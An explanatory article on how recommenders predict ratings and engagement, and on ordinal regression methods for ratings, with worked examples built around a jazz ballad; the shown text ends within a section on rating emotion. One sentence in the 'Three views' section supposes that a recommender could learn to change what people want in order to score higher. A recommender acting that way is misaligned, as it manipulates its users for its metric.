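# Models that predict how people respond to content, and the effects of optimising for their predictions

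## What is being predicted, and how a prediction decides what people see

A response-prediction model estimates how people will judge a song, film, video or post, or what they will do with it. Engineers build one by fitting a statistical model to past cases in which people rated, labelled, finished or skipped an item. The model links those responses to features of the item, the person or both. It can then predict how someone will respond to an item they have never encountered, such as a song released that morning.

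These models are best known for their use in recommenders, which choose and order items for each person according to that person's predicted responses. Recommenders fill the home pages of Netflix and YouTube, the feeds of Facebook and X, and the personal playlists of Spotify and of Deezer, a French music streaming service. YouTube reports in its history of the system that recommendations drive more viewing on the site than channel subscriptions or search do.

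### Description, reaction and behaviour

Suppose a jazz singer uploads a slow, sad ballad. A model can predict how most people would describe it, for example as melancholy or as jazz. That prediction doesn't depend on who is listening, and it is correct, roughly, if a panel of people would agree with it. A model can also predict whether a particular listener, Anna, will like the ballad. Or it can predict what Anna will do, such as play it to the end, save it, or skip it after ten seconds.

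A song's mood, whether a listener likes it and whether she skips it are separate questions. Two listeners can agree that a song is melancholy while one loves it and the other finds it dreary. A listener may also like a song and still skip it because she is at the gym. Deezer ran into this problem with Flow, a button that starts an endless personal playlist. *Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) reports that some users enjoyed calm music at work but complained when Flow played it at a Friday night party.

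Behaviour can also overstate how much people value an item. YouTube's engineers realised in 2011 that a click did not mean the viewer was satisfied. In their example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on one video after another of people talking about the match from their bedrooms before finding the match itself. A system that counts clicks would record each of those disappointing videos as a success.

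### Where the labels come from

A model needs labelled examples to learn from. For descriptions of music, such as its mood, the labels often come from experts. Deezer's music curators marked thousands of songs as fitting or not fitting each of six moods, including "Chill", "Party" and "Melancholy". *Mood Classification Using Listening Data* (Korzeniowski, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) matched 67,000 tracks with mood labels from experts at AllMusic, an online music guide. At YouTube, trained evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, and a model extends their judgements to every video on the site.

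Volunteers also supply descriptions, often without meaning to. The blogging site LiveJournal let people attach a mood and a piece of music to each post. *Content-driven Music Recommendation* (2021), a survey of the field, covers research that assumes people's writing reflects what they feel as they listen. People who put two songs side by side in a playlist are judging that they belong together. Spotify had over two billion user-made playlists, and *Music Personalization at Spotify* reports that an analysis of them powers DiscoverWeekly, a personal playlist that changes each week. Artists can also describe their own songs. When they pitch one to Spotify's editors, they can choose up to two moods and two styles for it, according to *Spotify's Playlist Submission Tool*, a guide that the distributor AWAL wrote for its musicians.

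A company can learn how people react to content by asking them. YouTube invites viewers to give a video one to five stars. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a Facebook survey that asks, on a five-step scale, how well a video matches the viewer's interests. These answers are ordinal labels, meaning the steps have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the move from two stars to three need not mean the same as the move from four to five. Ordinal regression models are designed for such answers and estimate the probability of each step. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model on some of the answers it has, checks the predictions against the rest, and uses the model to predict how everyone else would answer.

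Far more data come from engagement signals, which are records of behaviour, such as clicks, plays, likes and viewing time, that a company uses as evidence that people liked something. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix members generate hundreds of billions of interaction events. These signals can be hard to interpret. YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012 to correct for misleading clicks, and views immediately fell 20%. But people also sat up late watching videos they regretted, so the company added the star-rating surveys. YouTube still lists such surveys among its main signals.

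Two signals from the same person can point to different wants. According to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025), subscribing to a podcast tends to express a long-term aim, such as learning a language, while playing an episode reflects what the person wants now. The same signal can also be more informative for some people than for others. Meta notes that a "like" is strong evidence for some Facebook users but useless for those who never press the button.

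Survey answers come closest to a person's reaction, but they are scarce compared with engagement signals, which record behaviour. A claim that a system "predicts what people like" therefore usually needs clarifying, because the system may be predicting survey answers or engagement.

### From upload to feed

No service publishes every step between a song's upload and its reaching a listener, and Deezer keeps the details of its playlist algorithm confidential. But the companies have described enough to trace most of the steps for the ballad.

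Choosing the ballad's first listeners takes little prediction. If the singer pitches the song at least seven days before release, Spotify adds it to her followers' Release Radar playlists. Deezer detects AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, but the ballad passes this screen. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has excluded more than 42 million tracks this way.

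To find new listeners for a song, music services rely on collaborative filtering, which infers taste from overlaps in behaviour. If people who play what Anna plays also play a certain song, Anna will probably like it too. In a common version, the model gives each listener and each song a short list of numbers, called a vector, and the predicted preference is the dot product of the two vectors. With two numbers each, suppose Anna is (0.9, 0.1), a quiet piano piece is (0.8, 0.3) and a metal track is (0.1, 0.9). The piano piece scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 and the metal track scores 0.18. The fitting procedure sets the numbers from play histories, without anyone deciding what they stand for, and songs with similar audiences end up with similar vectors.

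A new song has no play history and therefore no vector, which engineers call the cold-start problem. *Let's Get It Started* (Briand, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how Deezer handles this for new albums. A small neural network, trained on older releases, predicts the vector each album will have after a week of listening. It uses facts about the artist and label, plus any early streams and likes, and Deezer reruns it every four hours as plays come in. Editors had previously picked the albums by hand. In tests in spring 2023, the new method raised the rate at which people clicked on what they saw by 6% and showed listeners three times as many new albums each week.

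The singer's two earlier albums help her a lot here. *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (Tamm, Meehan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a new track's vector from its audio and the vectors of the artist's existing songs. Methods that use the artist in this way can more than double recall compared with methods that use the track's content alone. Recall is the share of the new songs people later played that the method had recommended to them. A debut artist has no existing songs for these methods to use.

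Deezer also uses descriptions of songs that are the same for every listener. It trained six classifiers, one per mood, on its curators' labels, and each gives a song a score between 0 and 1 based on its audio. When Anna picks "Melancholy", the system finds songs close to her in the vector space and drops those whose melancholy score is below a threshold.

### How several predictions become one order

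Recommenders can gather candidates using only their closeness to a listener. Most large recommenders then predict several responses to each candidate and combine the predictions. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes this process for Reels, Facebook's short videos. The system collects possible videos, cuts them to roughly 10 to 100 with a lightweight model, makes detailed predictions about those, and sorts them by a single score. The predictions include how likely the viewer is to watch the video to the end, like it, skip it, hide it, or ask to see less like it. Meta uses over 100 prediction models for Facebook's main feed because it considers none of them a perfect measure of value on its own.

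The single number that results is the ranking score. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum, and X describes the final score in its published code as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. Changing the weights can change the order of items even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, Anna has a 50% chance of finishing the ballad and a 10% chance of saving it, while for a dance track the figures are 70% and 2%. If a finish counts 1 and a save counts 2, the ballad scores 0.70 and the dance track 0.74, so the dance track goes first. If the company decides that a save is worth more and counts it as 5, the scores are 1.00 and 0.80, and the ballad goes first.

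Commercial terms can also influence recommendations at this point. Spotify's Discovery Mode lets artists and labels mark songs as priorities, which makes Spotify more likely to recommend them. Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams in the parts of the service where Discovery Mode runs.

The weighting can be built into a model's training instead of written as a visible formula. GenRec, the Netflix system that Li and colleagues describe, is a language model that takes a member's viewing history as text and scores the entire catalogue in one pass. During training, separate reward models weight each past viewing, giving more weight to the kinds that tend to bring members back or lead them to explore more of the catalogue. The engineers feared that training on raw viewing would favour binge-watching over discovery. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec beat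 the existing ranker by 0.006% on the company's core measure, a tiny gain but statistically significant at that scale.

This kind of design is harder for outsiders to inspect. Gregor Wiedemann makes this point about X in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, explaining that earlier releases of the code openly showed certain preferences, whereas a trained model now controls the selection.

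### The feedback loop

Anna finds the ballad fourth on her list and plays it to the end. The system then uses that play to make its next predictions, for her and for people like her. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that the system learns from to make its next recommendations.

*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), a study of Spotify's home page, notes that the system observes results only for the mix of content it chose to show. If the ballad had ranked five-hundredth, Anna would probably never have heard it, and the system would have had no data to correct the low score. Predictions also depend on other people's behaviour. Meta's prediction that a viewer will finish a reel uses the number of times others have finished it, so a reel that does well early by luck can keep getting higher predictions. On Twitter (now X), real-time data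 on a post came to dominate every other input as they built up, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

Engineers can counter this by exploring, which means sometimes showing items with uncertain prospects. Briand and colleagues tried a version that gives each new album's vector a margin of uncertainty and draws at random within it, so that an uncertain album occasionally ranks near the top, where users may or may not click on it. This version did no better than the plain method on clicks or exposure. They suspect that fixed items at the top of the list left too little room for exploration, and that the constant turnover of albums interfered with it.

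A feedback loop is not a fault in itself, because it also corrects a bad first prediction about the ballad within hours, provided that somebody hears the song.

### What "narrowing" can mean

Much of the argument about recommenders is over whether they narrow people's taste, but "narrowing" can mean three different things. The first is a fall in within-person diversity, as when Anna used to play jazz, folk and hip-hop and now plays mostly jazz. The second is concentration across people, where listening as a whole falls on fewer songs. The third is a preference shift, where Anna may no longer like folk even when she hears it. Play counts alone cannot establish a preference shift, because they record only what people chose from what was available to them.

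Evidence that individuals' listening has narrowed is not evidence that the audience has converged, or the reverse. If a hundred listeners each played a single song all year, and each chose a different song, each person's listening could hardly be narrower, but there would be no concentration across the audience. If all hundred instead played the same hundred songs, each person's listening would be varied even though the audience had converged.

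Something like this trade-off appears in the simulations in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019). The simulated users drifted towards ever more similar items with no recommender present. Adding one made each user's consumption more varied but made users more like one another. A simulation can show only that variety within each user's consumption and differences between users may move in opposite directions, not how often they do. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) sorted 144 studies, partly to distinguish such terms, and warn that a drop in diversity does not imply a rise in concentration.

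### Three views

One view holds that better predictions serve people better, because they save people from searching through millions of items and show them things they would not have found. A second holds that accurate prediction keeps people's tastes narrow, because the safest guess about what a person will like resembles what that person liked before. A third holds that a recommender scored on people's responses can learn to change what they want, if doing so makes a high score easier to get.

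The views differ on matters of fact: whether personalised recommendation narrows what people consume, and in which sense; whether repeated exposure changes what people like or only their habits; and what happens to content once people or machines select and make it to score highly. They also differ on which of Anna's clicks, survey answers and considered wishes should count when they conflict, a question that no measurement settles.

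## How ordinal regression turns ratings into predictions

Suppose a music service plays the sad jazz ballad to a panel and asks listeners to rate how melancholy it is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Their ratings are ordinal labels, so the steps between them need not be equal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) gives the example of people who move readily from 3 to 4 but keep 5 for something exceptional.

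Ordinal regression uses the order of the five answers without assuming that the steps between them are equal. If an engineer instead treated the answers as unrelated categories, training would penalise a guess of 1 no more than a guess of 4 when the right answer was 5. Treating the answers as ordinary numbers would preserve their order, but it would also assume that all the steps are equal.

### The cumulative model

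The most common form of ordinal regression is the cumulative model, which Peter McCullagh set out in general form in 1980. It gives each song a latent (unobserved) score, η (eta), on a continuous scale. A listener perceives that score plus random noise, ε, which stands for everything about the listener and the moment that the model leaves out.

Cut-points divide the latent scale into intervals, one for each answer. Five answers need four cut-points, θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ < θ₄. A listener answers 1 if the perceived score falls below θ₁, answers 2 if it falls between θ₁ and θ₂, and so on, up to 5 if it exceeds θ₄. The intervals can have any width, so the model allows for unequal steps.

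The probabilities follow from this. A listener answers k or lower exactly when η + ε is at most θₖ, or in other words when ε is at most θₖ − η. If F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x, then

P(Y ≤ k) = F(θₖ − η)

where Y is the answer. The probability of one particular answer is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities:

P(Y = k) = F(θₖ − η) − F(θₖ₋₁ − η)

For the lowest answer the second term is 0, and for the highest answer the first term is 1.

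F is usually either the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), or the cumulative normal distribution. The two give very similar results once their scales are matched. *Cumulative Link Models with the R package ordinal* notes that the logistic version is known as the ordered logit or proportional odds model, and the normal version as the ordered probit model. Political scientists were early users of these models. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) reports that McKelvey and Zavoina developed their ordered probit in 1975 to study votes in Congress on the 1965 Medicare bill.

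To make predictions for new songs, the model computes η from their features, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. For example, if a slow tempo adds 0.6 to the melancholy score, a minor key adds 0.5, and a steady drum part subtracts 0.3, a song with all three has η = 0.8. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to η and to every cut-point leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Software therefore has to fix the zero point, for example by setting one cut-point to zero.

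### Predicting answers about the ballad

Let the ballad's latent score be 0.8 and the cut-points be −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, with logistic F. The cumulative probabilities are

- P(Y ≤ 1) = F(−2.8) = 0.057
- P(Y ≤ 2) = F(−1.3) = 0.214
- P(Y ≤ 3) = F(−0.3) = 0.426
- P(Y ≤ 4) = F(1.2) = 0.769

Subtracting each from the next gives the first row of the table below. The most likely answer is 4, with a probability of about a third, and the average predicted answer is 3.53. The other rows show how the predictions change with the song or the rater.

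| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ballad, η = 0.8 | 0.057 | 0.157 | 0.211 | 0.343 | 0.231 | 3.53 |
| A sadder song, η = 1.8 | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.123 | 0.336 | 0.450 | 4.12 |
| The ballad, strict rater | 0.142 | 0.284 | 0.243 | 0.232 | 0.100 | 2.86 |
| The ballad, rater who avoids 1 and 5 | 0.008 | 0.206 | 0.211 | 0.535 | 0.039 | 3.39 |

Raising η by 1 moves probability towards the top of the scale. The chance of a 5 nearly doubles, while the chance of a 4 falls a little because slightly fewer listeners move from 3 to 4 than from 4 to 5. The mean rises by 0.59. Another rise of 1, to η = 2.8, would add only 0.43, because more of the predicted ratings are already at 5, the top of the scale.

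The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. When F is logistic, raising η by 1 multiplies the odds of answering above 1 by e, or about 2.72, and the odds of answering above 2, above 3 and above 4 by the same factor. This is why the model is called "proportional odds".

The strict rater hears the same song, but her cut-points are all 1 higher, at −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Her most likely answer is 2. Engineers could correct for her strictness fairly well by subtracting each person's average rating. That wouldn't work for the last rater in the table, whose outer cut-points are at −4 and 4. His average is close to the typical rater's, but he almost never answers 5, so a 5 from him is much stronger evidence that a song is melancholy.

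### Learning the weights and cut-points

The weights and cut-points aren't known in advance, so the software has to estimate them from ratings. Syiem and Velloso explain the idea using the share of people who give each answer. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution and 10% of people answer 1, the lowest cut-point is −1.28, because 10% of the distribution falls below that value. If another 15% answer 2, the next cut-point is −0.67, because 25% of the distribution falls below it.

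With many songs and features the software estimates everything together, usually by maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the ratings people actually gave. If the noise in each rating is independent, it is a product over all n ratings:

L = P(Y₁ = y₁) × P(Y₂ = y₂) × … × P(Yₙ = yₙ)

Each factor is a difference of two values of F, as above. If three listeners rate the ballad 3, 4 and 5 and the cut-points are held fixed, the likelihood at η = 0.8 is 0.211 × 0.343 × 0.231, or about 0.017. It peaks at 0.020 near η = 1.4 and falls to 0.019 at η = 1.8, so the latent score estimated from these three ratings is about 1.4. In a full model, the software adjusts the weights and cut-points instead of a separate η for each song. It takes the logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum, and searches for the maximum using the slope and curvature of that sum.

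The fitted model can then predict ratings for a song that nobody has rated, as long as its features are available. The basic model uses one weight per feature for the whole scale, so it assumes that a minor key shifts the odds equally at every cut-point. It also assumes that the noise has the same spread for every song. Both assumptions might fail for a song with ironic lyrics if some listeners found it devastating and others found it funny. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* (2022) describes the partial proportional odds model, which lets an effect differ between cut-points. Other extensions of the basic model estimate a separate spread for each item.

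### Why averaging ratings can mislead

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that comparing two items by their average ratings, as most people would with songs, can put them in the wrong order. A "metric" model treats the answers as numbers with equal steps between them.

Suppose listeners rate how much they like two songs from 1 to 5. Their latent opinions of each song are normally distributed, with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 3 for an experimental track, and a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for a pop song, on which listeners agree more. Everyone shares cut-points of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. For the experimental track, the chance of an answer of k or lower is F((θₖ − 5)/3), so 12% of listeners answer 1, 8% answer 2, 11% answer 3, 13% answer 4 and 57% answer 5, for an average of 3.93. For the pop song, 50% answer 5, 34% answer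 4, 14% answer 3 and very few answer lower. Its average is 4.32, which is higher than the experimental track's even though its latent mean is lower.

The flip happens because the scale stops at 5. A listener who adores the experimental track, with a latent score of 9, gives the same rating of 5 as one with a score of 4.6. Listeners who dislike it can still rate it as low as 1. A wide spread therefore lowers the average rating when most opinions are near the top of the scale.

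Liddell and Kruschke also demonstrate false alarms, in which two items with the same latent mean get different averages, and misses, in which a real difference disappears. They report that averaging several questions doesn't solve the problem. The ordered probit model they recommend needs to estimate both a mean and a spread for each group. A cumulative model that assumes the same spread for every song can put these two songs in the wrong order, just as an average does.

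Which song a service should recommend depends on its goal. A listener picked at random has an 84% chance of giving the pop song a 4 or 5, against 69% for the experimental track, so a service that wants to avoid disappointing people would choose the pop song, which also has the higher average rating. But the average ratings are misleading if they are read as measures of the latent mean.

Averages also depend on how the steps are numbered. Syiem and Velloso point out that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 carry the same ordinal information as 1 to 5. Suppose one song gets two 4s and another gets a 2 and a 5. With the usual numbering, their averages are 4 and 3.5, so the first song ranks higher. With the new labels, the averages are 16 and 21.5, so the second song ranks higher. A cumulative model gives the same answer under both numberings because it uses only the order of the labels.

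### When treating ratings as numbers is good enough

Treating ratings as numbers remains common. Liddell and Kruschke looked at every article in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the name of the agree-or-disagree scales that are a standard source of ordinal data. All the articles that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. Syiem and Velloso found more variety in a sample of 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference, the main meeting on human-computer interaction. Even so, 319 of the 527 statistical tests they classified assumed that distances between answers were meaningful. Of these, 154 were tests that many researchers choose in order to avoid strong assumptions, but which still subtract or average the raw answers.

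Defenders of the practice say that it is simple and usually leads to the same conclusions. Geoff Norman, a specialist in medical education research, argues for it in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010). According to *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, he used real and simulated data to show that the usual tests for numerical data work well on ordinal answers. *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* reports a similar result from a real survey, where tests that assume numerical data agreed in practically all cases with tests that don't. It suggests that they agreed because the survey had many respondents and the groups' answers had similar distributions. The reversal in the two-song example is unlikely under those conditions, since it depends on a large difference in spread.

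Ordinal models also make assumptions. In *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables*, Robitzsch (2020) criticises the standard advice to use them in factor analysis, a method for finding common traits behind many questions. The ordinal versions assume that the hidden quantities are normally distributed, which may be false, and Robitzsch notes that researchers seldom use more flexible models that relax this assumption. The objection also applies to the two songs, because five percentages can't prove that the opinions behind them follow a normal curve, and a different curve could imply different latent means.

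Even if averages and ordinal models agree in most studies, a researcher who only computes averages can't tell whether a given study is an exception. In research on happiness, *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* cites work by Schröder and Yitzhaki showing that linear and ordinal models can look alike even when renumbering the scale reverses many of the linear model's conclusions.

*A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) recommends ordinal models for answers with only a few levels. On a scale of 0 to 100, an ordinal model would need a hundred cut-points, many with little data nearby, so ordinary regression is often the better choice. Ordinary regression can also serve as a quick first check of which features clearly affect the answers.

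Much of this dispute is about testing whether two groups differ. A recommender instead predicts one person's rating of one item, so the most useful evidence for that task comes from comparing the prediction errors of models with and without cut-points.

### Personal cut-points in recommenders

An ordinal recommender can use the dot product from collaborative filtering as its latent score, then use cut-points to turn that score into a predicted rating. It can also give each person their own cut-points, so that a strict rater's 3 and a generous rater's 5 can reflect the same degree of liking.

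*Matchbox* (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2009) describes a recommender system built at Microsoft Research. The system forms a vector for each user and each item by adding up contributions from their features, such as the user's age and job, the film's genre, and the identities of both. It keeps a set of cut-points between ratings for each user and can let them drift, because people who have just given several high ratings tend to give another.

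The researchers tested Matchbox on MovieLens, a public data set with about a million ratings of 3,952 films by 6,040 people. They trained the model on all the ratings from 90% of the users, then gave it three-quarters of each remaining user's ratings and had it predict the rest. The best earlier result they cite had an average error of 0.69 stars. Matchbox with personal cut-points beat that result even without the taste vectors, using only a weighted sum of features. With both the vectors and the descriptive features, it also beat that result when given just 5% of each test user's ratings.

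People's rating habits explain much of this. Stern and colleagues plotted the ratings of four randomly chosen users and found that each relied on only a few of the five possible ratings. One never gave a 5, while two others gave 5 more often than any other rating. A model that learns that Anna rarely gives anything but 3s and 4s can predict her ratings quite well, even if it has learned very little about her taste.

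The cut-points may not account for all of the gain, because the two versions also differed in what they predicted. The ordinal version predicted the median of its distribution, which is the best choice for minimising average absolute error, while the version without cut-points predicted the mean. The gain in accuracy also doesn't translate directly into better recommendations. For one person with fixed cut-points, a higher latent score always means a higher expected rating, so the cut-points don't change the order in which she sees the films. They help indirectly, by separating a strict rater's habits from dislike while the system learns the vectors.

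Yehuda Koren and Joe Sill developed OrdRec, which adds an ordinal layer to existing recommenders. It can wrap most collaborative filtering methods built for numerical ratings, and its running time grows in proportion to the amount of data. They demonstrated it on ratings from Netflix and Yahoo! Music. The programme for the 2011 RecSys research conference marks their OrdRec paper as the best paper.

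OrdRec predicts a probability for every possible rating instead of a single number. A predicted average of 3 could mean that Anna will almost certainly give a film a 3, or that she is equally likely to give it a 1 or a 5. Showing her the film is riskier in the second case. *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback*, a later paper by Koren and Sill on the same framework, reports that confidence estimates based on the full distribution were more accurate than those from earlier methods.

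Ordinal regression also suits feedback that isn't numeric. An engineer may be confident that saving a song shows more liking than playing it to the end, and that playing it to the end shows more than skipping it, without knowing how much more. An ordinal model requires only that this order be correct, which it isn't when a listener skips a favourite song because she is at the gym.

### Neural networks that keep the steps in order

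A neural network can compute the latent score from a song's audio or a film's description, replacing the weighted sum. The simplest design leaves the rest of the cumulative model unchanged. In *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025) used this design to predict an exam question's difficulty from its text. Their model learns the gaps between cut-points and writes each gap as an exponential, which is always positive, so the cut-points stay in order. On two sets of exam questions, they found that this design did considerably better than the alternatives on complex tasks.

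Other designs split the rating into yes-or-no questions. A five-step scale needs four: is the rating above 1, above 2, above 3, above 4? One network estimates the probability of a yes to each question, and the predicted rating is 1 plus the number of probabilities above one half. If the network estimates the probabilities independently, they can contradict each other. For example, if it gives a 60% chance that the rating is above 2 and a 70% chance that it is above 3, the implied probability of a 3 is minus 10%.

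CORAL, a method from Cao and colleagues, prevents this by making the four questions share the same weights in the network's last layer, so that only a constant differs between them. This keeps the probabilities in order but limits what the network can learn, as Shi, Cao and Raschka explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021). CORAL has in effect the same structure as the cumulative model with logistic F, where the shared part is η and the constants are the cut-points. Whatever makes a song more likely to get a 5 instead of a 4 must also make it more likely to get a 2 instead of a 1.

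The same paper introduces CORN, which removes that restriction by changing the questions. The first is still whether the rating is above 1. The next asks whether it is above 2, given that it is above 1, and so on up the scale. For the ballad the four answers would be 0.943, 0.834, 0.731 and 0.403. Multiplying them in turn gives the chances of a rating above 1, 2, 3 and 4:

- above 1: 0.943
- above 2: 0.943 × 0.834 = 0.786
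- above 3: 0.786 × 0.731 = 0.574
- above 4: 0.574 × 0.403 = 0.231

Multiplying a probability by a number no greater than 1 can't increase it, so the probabilities stay in order whatever the network's weights are. Three of them exceed one half, so the predicted rating is 4.

CORN's flexibility leaves it with less data for learning about the higher ratings. To learn whether a rating is above 4 given that it is above 3, the network can use only the songs that people rated 4 or 5. If few people use the top steps of the scale, the network has little data for this last question.

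Shi and colleagues found that CORN predicted substantially better than CORAL. But much of their evidence comes from estimating people's ages from photographs, and years are evenly spaced, while the points on an opinion scale may not be. Their data also included 13,868 images that people had rated for beauty from 1 to 5. They averaged each image's ratings and rounded the result to the nearest whole number to get a single label, which removed the disagreement between raters before the model was trained.

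Thuy and colleagues argue that the usual ways of scoring predictions also waste information. Counting exact matches treats a prediction that is one step off the same as one that is far off, and uses only the most likely answer. They use the discrete ranked probability score, which compares the predicted cumulative probabilities with the real answer. For each cut-point, the score takes the predicted probability of an answer at or below it, subtracts 1 if the real answer was at or below it and 0 if not, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares, and a lower total is better. If a listener gives the ballad a 4, the probabilities in the table above score 0.28. If she gives it a 1, they score 1.89, while a prediction of 4 with certainty would score 3. When a prediction is certain, the score is the number of steps between the predicted answer and the real one.

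### Learning from comparisons

A service can avoid cut-points altogether by asking which of two songs is more melancholy. The standard model for such answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each song a score s and sets the probability that people choose song i over song j as

P(i over j) = eˢⁱ / (eˢⁱ + eˢʲ) = F(sᵢ − sⱼ)

with F the logistic function again. If the ballad scores 0.8 and another song scores −0.2, people pick the ballad 73% of the time. The fitting procedure is also maximum likelihood, with one factor for each comparison.

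When raters compare items, a strict rater and a generous one can give the same answer because neither has to decide what counts as a 4. Some researchers favour comparisons for emotions because they consider feelings ordinal by nature. The formula used to model these comparisons is also common in reward models, which developers use to train generative systems.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculate how much more data a ranking needs when the cut-points are unknown. In their model everyone agrees on the order of the items, and each person answers yes to every item whose score is above a personal cut-point. Only someone whose cut-point lies between two songs' scores can tell them apart. A nearly perfect ranking of n items therefore takes a number of people that grows with n². A sorting procedure that uses comparisons needs a number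 of questions that grows with n log n. For 1,000 songs, ignoring constant factors, the ratings would take a million people and the sorting about 10,000 comparisons.

Real ratings probably lose less information than that calculation implies, because it leaves out noise. In the cumulative model, the share of people who answer yes rises smoothly with the latent score, so enough noisy answers can separate two songs even if everyone has the same cut-point. The calculation does explain why it helps to have raters who differ in strictness. If everyone were equally strict and perfectly consistent, the answers to a yes-or-no question would split the songs into two groups but give no order within each.

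Comparisons have limits too. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single score per song explains every choice, so it can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A service that knows Anna prefers one song to another doesn't know whether she likes either of them. Ratings of 1 for both would show that she likes neither. Engineers can turn ratings into comparisons by recording that a song with a 5 beat a song with a 3, but this discards ties and treats a 5 against a 1 the same as a 5 against a 4.

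### What a yes-or-no answer loses

Services often reduce a five-point rating to two categories, for example by counting 4 and 5 as "liked". In the cumulative model, this keeps one cut-point and discards the other three. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* notes that merging levels can make a medical trial less likely to detect a real effect.

How much information is lost depends on which cut-point is kept. For the ballad, if the cut-points are known, recording only whether each answer was at least 4 keeps about 79% of the statistical information about η, so the service would need about 27% more ratings to estimate it as precisely. Recording only whether each answer was a 5 would require 75% more ratings. Keeping only the boundary between 1 and 2, which nearly all answers fall above, would require almost six times as many.

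Collecting more yes-or-no ratings can't recover all the information lost from the five-step scale, because the share of people who answer yes depends on both the latent mean and the spread, and one number can't separate them. The experimental track, with a latent mean of 5.0 and a spread of 3, gets a 4 or 5 from 69% of listeners. So does a song with a latent mean of 4.0 and a spread of 1. The difference is obvious with all five steps, because 12% of listeners give the experimental track a 1 and hardly anyone gives the other song a 1.

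Yes-or-no responses can still be the better choice if there are many more of them. Matchbox treats them as a special case with a single cut-point at zero. Stern and colleagues applied that version to 24 million displays of search adverts, recording only whether people clicked, and few services could collect that many star ratings.

### When a genre label is a matter of degree

Ordinal regression is usually unsuitable for predicting genre, because genres such as jazz, folk and hip-hop have no natural order, and numbering them would not create one. If each song has exactly one genre, a classifier can give every genre a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. If a song can have several genres, the usual approach is a separate yes-or-no label for each. Matchbox describes films this way, with a 1 for every genre that applies.

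Ratings of how strongly a label fits are ordered, so the cumulative model applies to them directly. For example, listeners can rate how well "jazz" describes a song from 1 to 5, just as they can for melancholy. Each genre gets its own latent score, so a song can be strongly jazz and moderately folk. The tag genome, a data set that scores how strongly tags apply to films, draws on answers of this kind.

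Yes-or-no labels don't measure strength, though scores learned from them can look as if they do. Deezer's melancholy scores, for example, come from a classifier trained on curators' yes-or-no labels, so a song that every curator would call mildly melancholy could score close to 1. Raising the threshold for a "Melancholy" playlist would select songs that more clearly belong in the category, but might leave out some of the saddest songs in the catalogue.

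## How well models predict mood, genre and similar judgements

A mood model learns from people's judgements, so its accuracy depends on how well people can report the mood of a song or scene. Early software for recognising emotion sorted recordings into categories such as "angry" and "happy", but real emotions rarely fit a single category. Many researchers now use two scales instead. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to intense. A sad jazz ballad and an angry metal track both have low valence, but the ballad has low arousal and the metal track has high arousal.

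Tarvainen, Sjöberg and colleagues (2014), in *Content-Based Prediction of Movie Style, Aesthetics, and Affect*, add a third scale by splitting arousal into energetic arousal, from tired to awake, and tense arousal, from calm to tense. A scene in which someone hides motionless from a killer would have low energetic arousal and high tense arousal.

Raters also need to know whether to report perceived emotion, which is what a song or film expresses, or felt emotion, which is what it stirs in the audience. Tarvainen, Laaksonen and Takala (2020) point out in *Film Mood and Its Quantitative Determinants in Different Types of Scenes* that viewers who aren't scared by a horror film can still tell that it is meant to be scary. They consider perceived emotion the better target for software because people agree about it more closely than about felt emotion.

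### Rating an emotion or ranking it

FeelTrace, a popular tool for labelling emotion, shows the rater a disc with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. The rater moves a dot around the disc while a video plays, and the software records the dot's position several times a second. In *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso argue that people can't reliably give absolute values like these, but can reliably say which of two moments is happier or more intense.

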